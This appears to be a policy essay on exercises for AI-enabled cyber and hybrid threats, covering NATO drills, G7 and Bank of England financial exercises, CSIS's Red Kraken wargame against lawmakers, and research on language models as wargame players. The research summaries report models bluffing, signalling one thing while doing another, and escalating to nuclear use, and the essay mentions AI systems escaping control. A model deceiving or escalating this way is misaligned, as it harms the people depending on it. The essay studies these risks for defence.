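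Finally, the governments' public statements have to agree, and there is little time to write them. After 19 drones entered Poland, a large online campaign to blame Ukraine rather than Russia began within four hours, according to Jānis Sārts, director of NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026) quotes him on SYNESIS 2026, an October exercise in which teams from 13 countries tried to prevent panic in a society simulated by AI. The simulation measured public reactions as events developed, so players quickly saw the effect of a clumsy statement, which is not possible in a seminar discussion. But the reactions depend on how the Latvian developers built the model, so statements that reassure the simulated public may not reassure real people in Riga or Warsaw.

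### The NATO exercise with Ukrainian attackers

Earlier in 2026, NATO teams faced human opponents in a three-day exercise hosted by the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland. The centre opened in February 2025, and 20 of its 60 staff come from Ukraine. The German armed forces paid for the exercise and the French company Atos supplied the software, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians playing Russia came close to beating NATO in cyber war exercise* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. JATEC's *About the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre* lists the development of opposing forces for NATO exercises among the centre's activities for the year.

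Ukrainian specialists played Karti, an authoritarian state with an old claim to its neighbour's territory. NATO teams defended the neighbour, Perantsa, in three scenarios: a cyber attack on the power grid, a flood and a cyber attack on the banking system. The flood was also man-made, according to *Ukraine nearly routed NATO team in cyberwar simulation based on Russian scenario*, another summary of the Financial Times report. During each crisis, Karti filled social media with AI-generated posts that called Perantsa's government corrupt and incompetent and claimed only Karti could help. The NATO side appealed for national unity and warned against looting.

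AI therefore had a narrower role than in Robot Insurgency. It wrote propaganda about the damage, and the published accounts do not describe an AI agent breaking into the power grid. Kutielieva (2026), in *NATO narrowly repels attack in Russian-style cyber warfare simulation*, likewise says the exercise was meant to test members' readiness for the kind of disinformation campaigns Ukraine faces daily. The results are more useful to a government press office than to a team planning to contain an AI-enabled intrusion.

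NATO won narrowly in two of the three scenarios. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, presents this as a successful defence of critical infrastructure. However, the judges were academics and disinformation experts who marked Karti down for failing to keep to a few core messages. They seem to have scored persuasion, so the narrow wins are weak evidence that NATO could have protected the infrastructure.

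The judges may also have penalised realistic tactics. A Ukrainian participant replied that in real life the core messages change every day, as Russia's do. Communications experts tend to value consistency, but a campaign meant only to make people distrust their government may not need it. Organisers could have checked the judges' assessment by showing both sides' messages to a few hundred people in a member country and asking whom they believed.

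Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rötter, who directs the German armed forces' Centre for Digitalization, said that the Ukrainians worked faster, were more creative and used AI more skilfully. Their experience of Russian operations is a likely reason. Playing the attacker may also have helped, because an attacker can post an accusation without checking it, while a government has to establish the facts and get several ministries to agree. NATO could separate the two explanations by running the exercise again with the Ukrainians defending Perantsa. If they are still faster, the allies can learn from their working methods as well as from their experience of Russia.

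Rötter's criticism of her own side is probably the most useful result for policymakers. She said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other" and do not always align their communication. Some players were in Poland and others joined from their home countries, and they had trouble synchronising their responses across time zones. This problem would not have appeared if everyone had been in one room. The organisers could not reproduce fear. Alexandru Fotescu, a researcher at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, pointed out that people at war have an emotional and existential involvement that players lack.

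### AI agents at Crossed Swords

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training institution, held this year's Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. AI agents took part in the cyber operations, along with more than 250 people from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). The exercise trains people in offensive cyber operations and combines these with kinetic operations, which use physical force (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*).

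Participants built, deployed and evaluated agents using Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders access to AI for security work. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026) reports an emphasis on human oversight. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also helped the operators during the exercise.

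Technical exercises let observers measure things that ministers can only guess at. If an operator sends an AI agent to find a way into an enemy's radar network, observers can time it, count its mistakes and see whether it enters a hospital's computers on the way. They can also watch the person supervising it. Human approval of each important step, which governments often promise, provides little protection if the supervisor receives 200 requests an hour and approves them all.

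Crossed Swords could not show whether a government would authorise such an operation, or whether an ally would object to an agent passing through servers on its territory. Participants already have permission to attack, since attacking is the purpose of the exercise. Those questions belong in a discussion among ministers, which will be better if it uses measurements from the technical exercise. If supervisors needed four minutes to judge a request and the attack left them only one, for instance, ministers would have to choose between a slower agent and less supervision. That resembles the choice about risk that General Eubank drew from the US Army's exercise.

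To inform that choice, NATO would need to record the agents' failure rates and unintended actions as well as their successes, and it should not leave this to the supplier. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (small units of text) a month from its models, so the company has a commercial interest in how governments judge the technology.

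Live exercises are also growing. More than 1,800 specialists practised defending energy, aviation and rail systems in Cyber Coalition 26, NATO's largest cyber exercise so far, according to UNN's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026). An exercise of this size trains many more people than a ministers' tabletop could, but it is unlikely to include the person who must decide whether to close an airport.

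### Financial authorities: exercises held and exercises planned

Banks in different countries rely on the same software, cloud companies and payment systems, so an attack on one supplier can disrupt many of them. In an August 2026 letter to G20 ministers, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned about the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He called on firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). CISA used a financial scenario in 2024 to test a playbook with companies, whereas the newer exercises focus on coordination between ministries, central banks and supervisors.

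The G7 held a cross-border cyber exercise before it decided to hold exercises on AI. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes the exercise, which ended on 18 May and simulated a large-scale cyber attack on all the member countries. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities tested improvements that earlier simulations and workshops had suggested, and the group adopted a long-term plan for more frequent exercises. The release does not mention AI in the scenario. Both it and the Bank of Canada's version (2026) call the exercise a success without reporting any decisions or faults from it. They are good evidence that the exercise took place and of who took part, but not that the authorities coordinated well.

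The day after the exercise ended, the ministers agreed in Paris to exchange more information among experts because of AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026). MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that in June the G7's leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to examine AI's opportunities and risks in the financial sector.

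The decision on exercises followed in October, when ministers and governors met in Bangkok. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, told reporters that deputies had discussed tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models and that ministers had now approved the exercises. An official in her ministry said the results would be used to revise crisis handbooks and that private institutions might join, depending on the scenario. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) relays both statements from Reuters. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) adds that officials had not set a date.

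In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England warns that more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank used the report to confirm plans for a stress test with a frontier AI scenario and an exercise on how authorities would coordinate.

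| Activity | Organiser | Status in early December 2026 | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border coordination exercise | G7 Cyber Expert Group | Held, ended 18 May 2026 | Large cyber attack on all G7 countries |
| Industry-wide simulation | Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group (UK) | Held, October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Announced by the Bank of England | Scheduled for December 2026 | Several frontier AI incidents at once |
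| G7 tabletop exercises on AI | G7 finance ministries and central banks | Approved October 2026, no date | AI-driven cyber attacks on the financial system |
| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test | Bank of England | Planned for 2027 | Disruption involving frontier AI |

A stress test examines how institutions would hold up under a severe shock, while a tabletop examines what people would decide. If attackers destroyed a bank's records, a stress test would assess how long the bank would need to rebuild them, whether that night's payments could go out, and how a failure to make those payments would affect other banks. Supervisors can compare the results across banks and demand improvements. In a tabletop on the same attack, officials might have to decide whether to close a payment system, which foreign central bank to warn first and what to tell the public.

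Banks have a reason to look strong to their supervisor, so a stress test needs evidence for their answers, such as records of a real recovery drill. Colliander writes that in May 2026 the Swedish supervisor, Finansinspektionen, found gaps in the continuity, crisis and recovery plans of the 50 financial firms it had surveyed. Grading would not suit a tabletop exercise, which depends on a no-fault environment.

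Stress tests and tabletop exercises work best together. A stress test might find that a large bank needs three days to restore its accounts, and organisers could start a tabletop from that figure. The Bank of England has planned the tabletop first. Its authorities will practise in December, before the 2027 stress test has produced any recovery times, so they will have to assume some or take them from earlier work. They could record those assumptions and repeat the exercise if the test contradicts them.

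The Bank is also considering AI as the topic of its next system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines the whole financial sector rather than individual firms. It had not decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). One concern is that AI trading agents might all react to a shock in the same way and make it worse. That could happen without an attacker, so it needs a different exercise from one on cyber attacks.

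### Inviting a rival

Allies can practise warning China or Russia without either being present, but they can only guess at the reply. A joint exercise with either country could be a confidence-building measure, a step that makes states' behaviour more predictable to reduce the risk of an unwanted conflict. Cold War examples include hotlines and invitations to foreign observers to watch military manoeuvres. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop that listed tabletop exercises among such measures for advanced AI. They argue that these measures are easier to start than treaties because they are usually voluntary, can begin small and are easy to change or abandon.

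The Guardian reported in *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012) that officials from both countries took part in two unofficial games in 2011, organised by CSIS and a Beijing institute. In the first, each side described what it would do if a sophisticated computer virus hit it. In the second, each described how it would react if it knew the other side had launched the attack. Neither side had to reveal its hacking tools to answer. But the players knew their rival was listening, so their answers are better evidence of what each government wanted the other to believe than of what it would do.

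The main objection is that such a game can reveal plans and weaknesses. A rival could learn how far it can go if a player says that the government would not retaliate for a two-day power cut, or what to attack if a player says that hospitals can last only 36 hours without their records. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that states are often reluctant to make security agreements that require much openness about their capabilities. A rival can also mislead the other players by deliberately playing more cautiously than it would act.

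Whether the benefits outweigh this depends on what might start a conflict. If the danger is a misunderstanding, such as one government mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other, both gain from having practised calling each other. If one of them is planning an attack, the exercise mostly helps the attacker. Shoker and colleagues emphasise misperception, which they see as a prominent cause of the twentieth century's bloodiest wars. A government that doubts this can still choose a scenario in which neither country is responsible. The American players in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing for that kind of emergency, and a joint exercise could test who would answer, in which language, and what evidence they would accept.

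Shoker and colleagues offer a way to limit what players reveal. They note that research on making AI safer is partly separate from research on making it more capable, so rivals can cooperate on safety without sharing their work on capabilities. In an exercise, players could discuss how to confirm that an AI system has escaped control and how to warn each other, without discussing their own cyber forces, their real networks or the point at which they would retaliate. Retired officials and academics are the safest first players, since nobody will mistake their answers for government policy. Serving officials can join later if both governments find the first sessions useful.

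### Whom to invite and what to share

The choice of countries, like the choice of company representatives, depends on the decision being discussed. A country should take part if the others need its consent, its information or its signature on a statement.

| Decision | Countries | Rank | Shared material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a cross-border payment system for a day | Those whose banks depend on it | Deputy finance ministers and deputy central bank governors | One timeline of outages and recovery times |
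| Blame a state publicly | Those expected to sign the statement | Senior foreign ministry officials, with press officers | A common summary, plus intelligence for particular countries only |
| Ask an AI developer to suspend attackers' accounts | The developer's home country and those under attack | Heads of cyber agencies, with government lawyers | A sheet on what the model can do and whom a suspension would affect |
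| Warn a rival about a runaway AI system | The two rivals | Retired officials and academics at first | An entirely fictional case, with no real networks |

FDD proposes adding Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea to NATO's exercises so that allies can learn from their experience of China. That is sensible for a scenario about China, but the Bydgoszcz exercise provides no direct evidence for it because none of the four had a role in its scenario. Players there already struggled with time zones, and adding these countries could make this worse. Tokyo is seven or eight hours ahead of Warsaw, so a Japanese team would need a deputy who can make decisions at night, an arrangement that is also worth testing.

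Large groups leave each person little time to speak. In a two-hour session with three players from each of five countries, each person would have eight minutes. It is usually better to have one speaker per country, with colleagues in a separate room or on the telephone. The speaker then has to get several ministries to agree on a position before presenting it to the allies, and Rötter saw the NATO teams fall short at this step.

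Delegations should be of similar rank. If one country sends a deputy minister and another sends an official who must refer every question to the capital, the deputy minister will make the decisions. Deputies can play first, and ministers can then take up any disagreements left unresolved. Military officers should not be the only participants, even at NATO. A British officer at one of its cyber exercises told The Record that the armed forces like to imagine they would be in charge of everything, and that hybrid scenarios stretch them.

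All the delegations also need the same sheet of AI assumptions, because they start with different knowledge. In May 2026 Japan was still waiting for access to Mythos, which some American companies and groups could already use, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Without a common sheet, players from a country with access may describe the attackers' abilities from experience, and the others cannot check what they say. The country with the best information should help write the sheet, but a colleague from a country without access should edit it and remove anything the evidence provided does not support.

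The organisers also need to agree beforehand who owns the record of the exercise. Each country could keep its private notes and approve a short common list of problems, each with an official responsible for fixing it. A country that fears embarrassment can leave its own failures off the common list, but it should at least have to name a contact the others can reach at night.

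## Games against an active opponent, human or AI

In most of the exercises described so far, the organisers scripted the attackers' moves in advance. One exception was the exercise in Bydgoszcz, where NATO teams faced Ukrainian players. When an opponent makes decisions during the session, a choice that would look sensible in a scripted crisis may turn out to help the attackers.

Suppose ministers disconnect six hospitals and announce that patients are safe because staff can work on paper for 36 hours. In a scripted exercise, the next inject is already written and stays the same whatever they announce. A person playing the attackers would now know how long the government thinks it has. That player might hit the ambulance dispatch system in the 35th hour, or instead attack the company that delivers the hospitals' medicines, which nobody thought to protect. The ministers would discover that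 they had assumed the attackers would not change targets.

An active opponent also makes sessions harder to compare and adjudicate. A person playing China may do whatever wins the game, or whatever an American would do in Beijing's place, rather than what China would do. Specialists who could play China more faithfully are scarce, and CSIS used an AI agent instead.

### Lawmakers against Red Kraken

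On 21 July 2026, members of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China played the US government in a game at CSIS. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names five of them: the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul, and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. Committee staff also took part. An AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. According to CSIS, the agent's builders trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It also drew on studies of cyber strategy, including CSIS's own, and on a second agent that predicted American moves.

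The scenario starts in the summer of 2027, when China holds its largest military exercise yet around Taiwan and in effect quarantines the island. American officials cannot tell whether Beijing is applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. Intelligence analysts suspect that Chinese hackers have begun targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. Players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving troops would deter China or make the crisis worse.

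Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten "attack surfaces". Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five belonged to what CSIS calls the emerging AI layer: credential targeting, misinformation, sensor manipulation, logistics optimisation and prompt injection. A side won by having three more tokens on a surface than its opponent. CSIS does not make clear whether this won the whole turn or only that surface.

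| Turn | American defence | Red Kraken's attack | Effect or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread between traditional infrastructure and AI weaknesses | Concentrated on West Coast ports | Ports disrupted for roughly three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running |
| 2 | Protected major transport hubs but left key commercial services exposed | Ports again, plus logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers, terminals and government customers | To disrupt the contractors on whom the military depends |
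| 3 | Still spread over many surfaces | Undefended AI-enabled logistics software, including its training data, supplier connections, access keys and human approval steps | To corrupt the information used to forecast demand, schedule cargo and assign scarce capacity |

Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding conclude in their CSIS account that Beijing could gain more from delay and uncertainty than from permanent damage. A few days of congestion at the ports could hold up troops and munitions, and occupy senior officials still working out whether a war had started.

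They recommend that Congress fund games with AI agents at CISA, the intelligence agencies, the Department of War and the transport agencies. The games should vary the warning time, the order of attacks, companies' cooperation and the risk of escalation. They also recommend that Congress renew the information-sharing law for a long period and support two bills on state and local cyber security, one to restore a centre through which states share threat information and one to extend grants to 2035, perhaps with matching money for ports. The intelligence agencies should track how adversaries adopt AI and have experts on call. CISA and other agencies should map the commercial software, cloud companies and AI systems that a military mobilisation relies on. Federal contracts should require protections such as phishing-resistant logins, backups that nobody can alter, tight limits on what AI agents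 may do, and procedures for working by hand.

The proposal to map commercial software follows most directly from the game, since the second and third turns were about that software. The case for the information-sharing law and the state grants may be sound, but the players never compared a country that had those measures with one that did not.

### The rules as an allocation game

Game theorists call this kind of contest a Colonel Blotto game, and have studied it since the mathematician Émile Borel described a version in 1921. Two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever has more troops on a battlefield takes it. If the two sides are evenly matched and commit at the same time, any fixed plan usually has a counter, so each commander does better to choose unpredictably among several. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) points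 out that this analysis suits very simple games with fixed options especially well.

The CSIS game differs from the classic version in two ways. A side needed a lead of three tokens to win a surface, and the attacker moved after seeing the defence. CSIS describes Red Kraken as responding to the American team's allocation in the first turn and drawing on it in the second. If the defenders had placed *d* tokens on a surface, the attacker needed *d* + 3 to win it. An attacker who can see every *d* only has to take the surfaces in order, starting with the one that needs the fewest tokens, until the tokens run out.

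CSIS's account does not give the token totals, so the example below uses invented ones. Each side has 20 tokens for the ten surfaces, every surface is worth the same, and a three-token lead on one surface wins only that surface.

| What each side knows | Defence | Most surfaces the attacker can win |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sees the defence | 2 tokens on every surface | 4, at 5 tokens each |
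| The attacker sees the defence | 4 on each traditional surface, none on the AI surfaces | 5, at 3 tokens each |
| Neither side sees the other's choice | 4 on each of five surfaces picked by lot | 3 on average |
| The defender sees the attack | Enough on each attacked surface to prevent a lead of three | None |

No other defence would do better than the one in the first row. With 20 tokens on ten surfaces, the four weakest surfaces hold at most eight tokens between them. To win those four, the attacker has to match the eight tokens and add three more on each surface, which takes at most 20. An attacker who sees the defence can therefore always win at least four surfaces. If the defender moves second, it can use the same 20 tokens to avoid losing any surface, because it only has to stay within two tokens of the attacker on each one, which never takes more than 18.

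Red Kraken's shift towards undefended targets in the third turn therefore follows largely from the order of moves and the scoring. Ranking the surfaces by the number of defending tokens would have produced the same shift without drawing on Chinese doctrine. The game is weak evidence that Beijing would behave this way, though Beijing may well do so, since attackers generally look for weak points.

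The agent's concentration on ports is harder to explain by the rules alone. The American team spread its tokens in the first turn and protected the major hubs in the second, yet the agent attacked ports both times. If every surface counted equally, it should have attacked ports only if they were thinly defended. It may have valued them more highly because of real operations such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that has been hacking into American infrastructure for years. If so, this is the part of its play that the Chinese material affected. CSIS could settle the question by publishing the token allocations.

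Designers can avoid giving one side the advantage of moving second. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had both sides in a simulated nuclear crisis choose at the same time, because a side that can react to the other's move no longer has to predict it. Real cyber attackers can react only partly. They can scan a network for weaknesses before they strike, but they cannot see a whole country's defences, and they often have to get in long beforehand. A group that has spent two years getting into port systems cannot quickly transfer that access to a logistics company. A more realistic game might have the attacker place half its tokens before the defender moves and half after. The share placed beforehand could be smaller if the designers assume that AI makes new access much faster to obtain.

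The ten surfaces also overlap because they mix targets, such as ports, with methods, such as stealing credentials. Attackers might use a stolen password to get into a port. With separate tokens for each, players could believe they had protected the ports while leaving the passwords undefended. Somebody, or some model, must also have converted a lead in tokens into a disruption of three to five days. CSIS does not explain how, so officials should not use the figure to plan how long a port might be closed.

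### What the players could still learn

A lawmaker may know that nobody can defend everything, but still be surprised to see money spent on ports wasted because the attackers chose the booking software. The rules required the American team to leave something weak, but not logistics software in particular. Red Kraken had already attacked such software in the second turn, yet the team left the AI-enabled part of it undefended in the third. One possible explanation is that people who picture infrastructure as cranes and railway tracks tend to overlook the software that assigns the cargo. This is a guess based on one team, but CSIS could easily check it by recording what other teams leave undefended in their first turn.

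Players can also learn to ask what happens after the attackers win. If a port can assign cargo by hand for a week, losing its software does much less harm. Several of CSIS's recommendations concern such recovery, but in the game as CSIS describes it, players used tokens only to contest surfaces. If they could also spend tokens on recovery, they would have to choose between keeping attackers out and limiting the damage, which is closer to the choice Congress faces when it writes a budget.

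Defense One reports that journalists left the room before the game began, so outsiders have only CSIS's account of how the members played. Some members already had firm views. McCaul told the room beforehand that the committee had received extensive briefings on AI, including on Anthropic's Mythos, and that China was three to five months behind. His concern about AI after the game would therefore be weak evidence that the game had influenced him.

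### The Taiwan simulation reported in October 2026

Organisers of another exercise on Taiwan drew a different lesson, saying Washington needs to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting a war (DiMolfetta, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*, 2026). They think the United States is better prepared for a Chinese military operation, although they consider one less likely (Novinky.cz, *USA nejsou připravené na čínské kyberútoky na Tchaj-wanu*, 2026).

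This warning is about Chinese cyber attacks in general, not AI-enabled ones specifically. It is safest to treat the simulation as evidence on cyber conflict over Taiwan rather than on AI-enabled attacks, unless its organisers show that it involved AI.

An exercise also cannot establish that pressure short of war is more likely than an invasion. Organisers usually start with that belief. FDD's *Targeting Taiwan* (2024) describes economic coercion backed by cyber attacks as Beijing's most logical approach, and FDD and the Taiwan Academy of Banking and Finance built an exercise around such a campaign, without bombing or landings. According to FDD (2025), it ran another exercise, Energy Siege, with a research centre in Taipei in the summer of 2025, in which China moves from diplomatic and economic pressure to a quarantine of Taiwan's energy imports. These exercises can show how a government might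 cope with gradual coercion, but intelligence assessments are a better basis for deciding how to divide spending between that danger and the wartime attacks in CSIS's game.

### Early studies of AI players

Researchers had tested language models as wargame players for more than two years before Red Kraken. Models are useful because a group of ministers can seldom play the same game twice, whereas a model is available at any hour and can repeat it a hundred times. However, a model may not play as people would.

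In January 2024 Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had five models each run eight fictional countries through a 14-day crisis, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Each simulation began with peace, an invasion or a cyber attack, and the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in some cases to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. The study gave governments a good reason not to let such models advise on a crisis, but it had no human players for comparison.

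*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in the same two-turn game on a US-China crisis. The simulated and human players agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The results also depended on which model the researchers used. Having the model write out a discussion among the players, rather than simply state the team's choice, could change how aggressive the simulated teams were or how many actions they took in total. The simulated players hardly responded to one another in these discussions, which is a serious weakness for simulating a cabinet, where ministers may change one another's minds.

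Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, an open-source system for games in which players can propose anything. One model acts as the umpire and others as players, and a person can take over any role. A minister could therefore play against an AI adversary or with a staff of AI advisers. In one demonstration, Snow Globe played through HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise on AI incidents, in under a minute. A small human group might need twenty minutes or more.

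In a second demonstration, the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, disputed a province. Hogan and Brennen told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to pursue the national goal even if that meant starting a war (a hawk). They ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with a dove in Azuristan and a hawk in Crimsonia, and 14 times with two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but the rise to 14 is unlikely to be.

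They contrast this with the finding by Lamparth and colleagues that models could not account for players' backgrounds. The two results are compatible. Hogan and Brennen wrote a willingness to go to war into the instructions, so they showed mainly that a model follows instructions. An agent playing a foreign government has to make harder inferences, such as how twenty years in the navy would change someone's judgement. Hogan and Brennen also advise against placing much trust in the exact frequencies.

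### Studies of newer models

The models of early 2024 are long out of date, and two studies from 2026 used much better ones. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and options as groups of MBA students in the United States. The four simulations concerned the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. For each country or organisation, players chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options.

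In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases. In the second round, which every simulation except the wildfire had, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Random picks from three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so by the second round the models agreed with the students about as often as chance would predict. Low agreement does not show that the models chose badly, since the students were not experts and two groups of students might have disagreed just as often. But the results give organisers no reason to think that a model can stand in for a human team after the opening of a crisis.

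Agreement was highest in the wildfire scenario and lowest in the Arctic one, where the players were rivals. The models mostly justified their actions by citing stability, coordination and lower risk, and showed little adversarial reasoning. This finding is tentative because another model, GPT-4o, classified the explanations and people checked only some of its work. If it holds, a model told only to play Beijing may be too accommodating an opponent. The models' actions were less gentle than their explanations, however, since all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round.

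In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, then chose a public signal and a private action that could differ from it. The models bluffed and reasoned about their opponents' beliefs. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence.

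The ranking reversed when the scenario had a deadline. Claude won all its games against the other models without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75 per cent. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the percentages are rough. Even so, an organiser who tested GPT-5.2 in an open-ended crisis might have judged it passive, then faced a much more dangerous opponent after adding a time limit to keep the session short.

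The two studies placed models in very different games, which may explain why their results look contradictory. The menus of options given to students in a teaching exercise offer few chances to deceive, whereas Payne's rules encouraged deception by separating what a leader announces from what the leader does. How a model plays one game is therefore a poor guide to how it will play another. This applies to Red Kraken too, and developers have released stronger models since both studies.

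### Validating an AI opponent

Jensen and Harding write that the game demonstrated "how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing". Showing that would require comparing the agent's choices with Beijing's, and a single game against American lawmakers includes no such comparison. CSIS already has the material for several useful comparisons.

It could build the agent from 120 of the documented operations and hold back the other 30 for testing. For each test, the agent would receive a description of the situation before the operation and predict the target and the method. Its predictions should be more accurate than those of a simple rule, such as always naming the sector that Chinese hackers have attacked most often. The 30 operations should also have come to light after the underlying model's training ended, because otherwise the model may reproduce them from its training data.

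An easier test is to give the same model Russian documents, or none at all, instead of the Chinese ones. If it still targets the ports and then the logistics software, the Chinese doctrine has little effect on its choices. The allocation analysis gives some reason to expect this result in the third turn.

CSIS could also ask several China specialists to play Red Kraken's position against the same American defence without seeing what the agent did. If the agent's choices differ from the specialists' no more than the specialists' choices differ from one another, a government that would have hired a specialist could reasonably use the agent instead, though the specialists may all be wrong about Beijing.

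Organisers also need to know how stable the agent's play is. They could run it 50 times against one defence, then repeat the runs after rewording the briefing, adding a deadline and changing the underlying model. If small changes produce different campaigns, players should see several, since a single one would mislead them about what to prepare for. If the agent will also play Tehran or Moscow, it needs a check for regional bias, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines with a simulation adapted from that of Rivera and colleagues. A human umpire, or at least a separate model under written rules, should judge the agent's success, including how long a port stays closed, rather than leaving this to the agent.

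None of these tests can show how China would behave in a war over Taiwan. The record includes only operations that somebody discovered, so the most successful ones may be missing, and it comes from peacetime, when hackers were mostly spying or preparing access. China has never used cyber attacks to try to stop an American mobilisation. An agent that passed every test would be a well-informed opponent to practise against, but its choices would not reliably predict China's.

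### Testing bills against an agent

Jensen and Harding propose that Congress test a bill's relevant provisions against a capable red agent during drafting, and that the executive branch do the same with new powers as it implements them. The idea has some merit, but how much depends on what "test" means.

Suppose Congress wants to know whether a grant for port security would work. Somebody has to decide how many tokens the grant is worth before the agent can play. In the invented game above, the attacker sees the defence and wins at least four surfaces. The attacker can still win four if the grant gives the defenders up to six more tokens, but a careful defender with seven more can hold the attacker to three. A staff member who values the grant at five tokens will therefore report that it fails, and one who values it at ten will report that it succeeds, though neither has learned anything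 about ports. A more capable agent would not help, because the answer depends on the number of tokens somebody assigned to the grant before the game began.

The agent would also face a bill that works exactly as written. In practice, a port may spend its grant on the wrong equipment, a court may narrow a new power, or a company may comply only on paper. Training on Chinese operations would not make the agent especially good at predicting these failures, which depend on American ports, courts and companies.

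A red agent is much better suited to looking for loopholes. Suppose a bill requires an electricity company to report any attack that cuts off more than 50,000 customers. An agent told to avoid attention might propose ten attacks on different companies that each cut off 40,000. Committee staff can check for that loophole by reading the bill, whether or not the agent behaves as Beijing would, and can then add a rule for linked attacks. The agent will also raise objections that make no sense, but staff can reject those quickly.

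Committees could try this now, alongside the lawyers, companies and human specialists who already look for such gaps. They should not give a bill credit for surviving, because the agent may have missed a weakness that a real attacker would find. If drafters revise the text until one agent can no longer beat it, they may only have learned how that agent plays. Committees should treat the list of loopholes as sensitive until the loopholes are closed, since it would be as useful to an attacker as to them.

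## Practising how to judge an AI cyber threat

Committee staff can read the bill to check a loophole that a red agent finds, but a minister cannot so easily check a claim that a new AI model can break into power stations. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises had to rely on the developer's word. Players can practise judging such claims without a full crisis scenario. Organisers choose evidence whose quality they already know, ask each player to write down a judgement of it, and then reveal the answer. If nobody knows the answer, players can compare their judgements with those of several specialists.

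Players should write down their judgements as percentages, because "a real possibility" may mean 10 per cent to one minister and 60 per cent to another. They should do this before anyone speaks, as in an allied exercise. A short case might take 15 minutes, so a two-hour session could fit six cases and some discussion. Some of the six should be false alarms, because otherwise players could score well by believing every report.

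### Breaking the judgement into questions

The question "How serious is it?" combines several that players do better to answer separately: whether the reported capability is real, whether it works outside the test, who can obtain it, what it would add to attackers' existing tools and, after an incident, who is responsible. A threat may look serious on one question and minor on another. If a model finds unknown flaws in well-defended systems but only its developer's staff can use it, the urgent task is to protect the developer. A freely available model may write excellent fraudulent emails but add little if criminals' existing emails already work. Players should also date each answer, because newer AI agents surpassed the results of RAND's novice study within a month of its publication.

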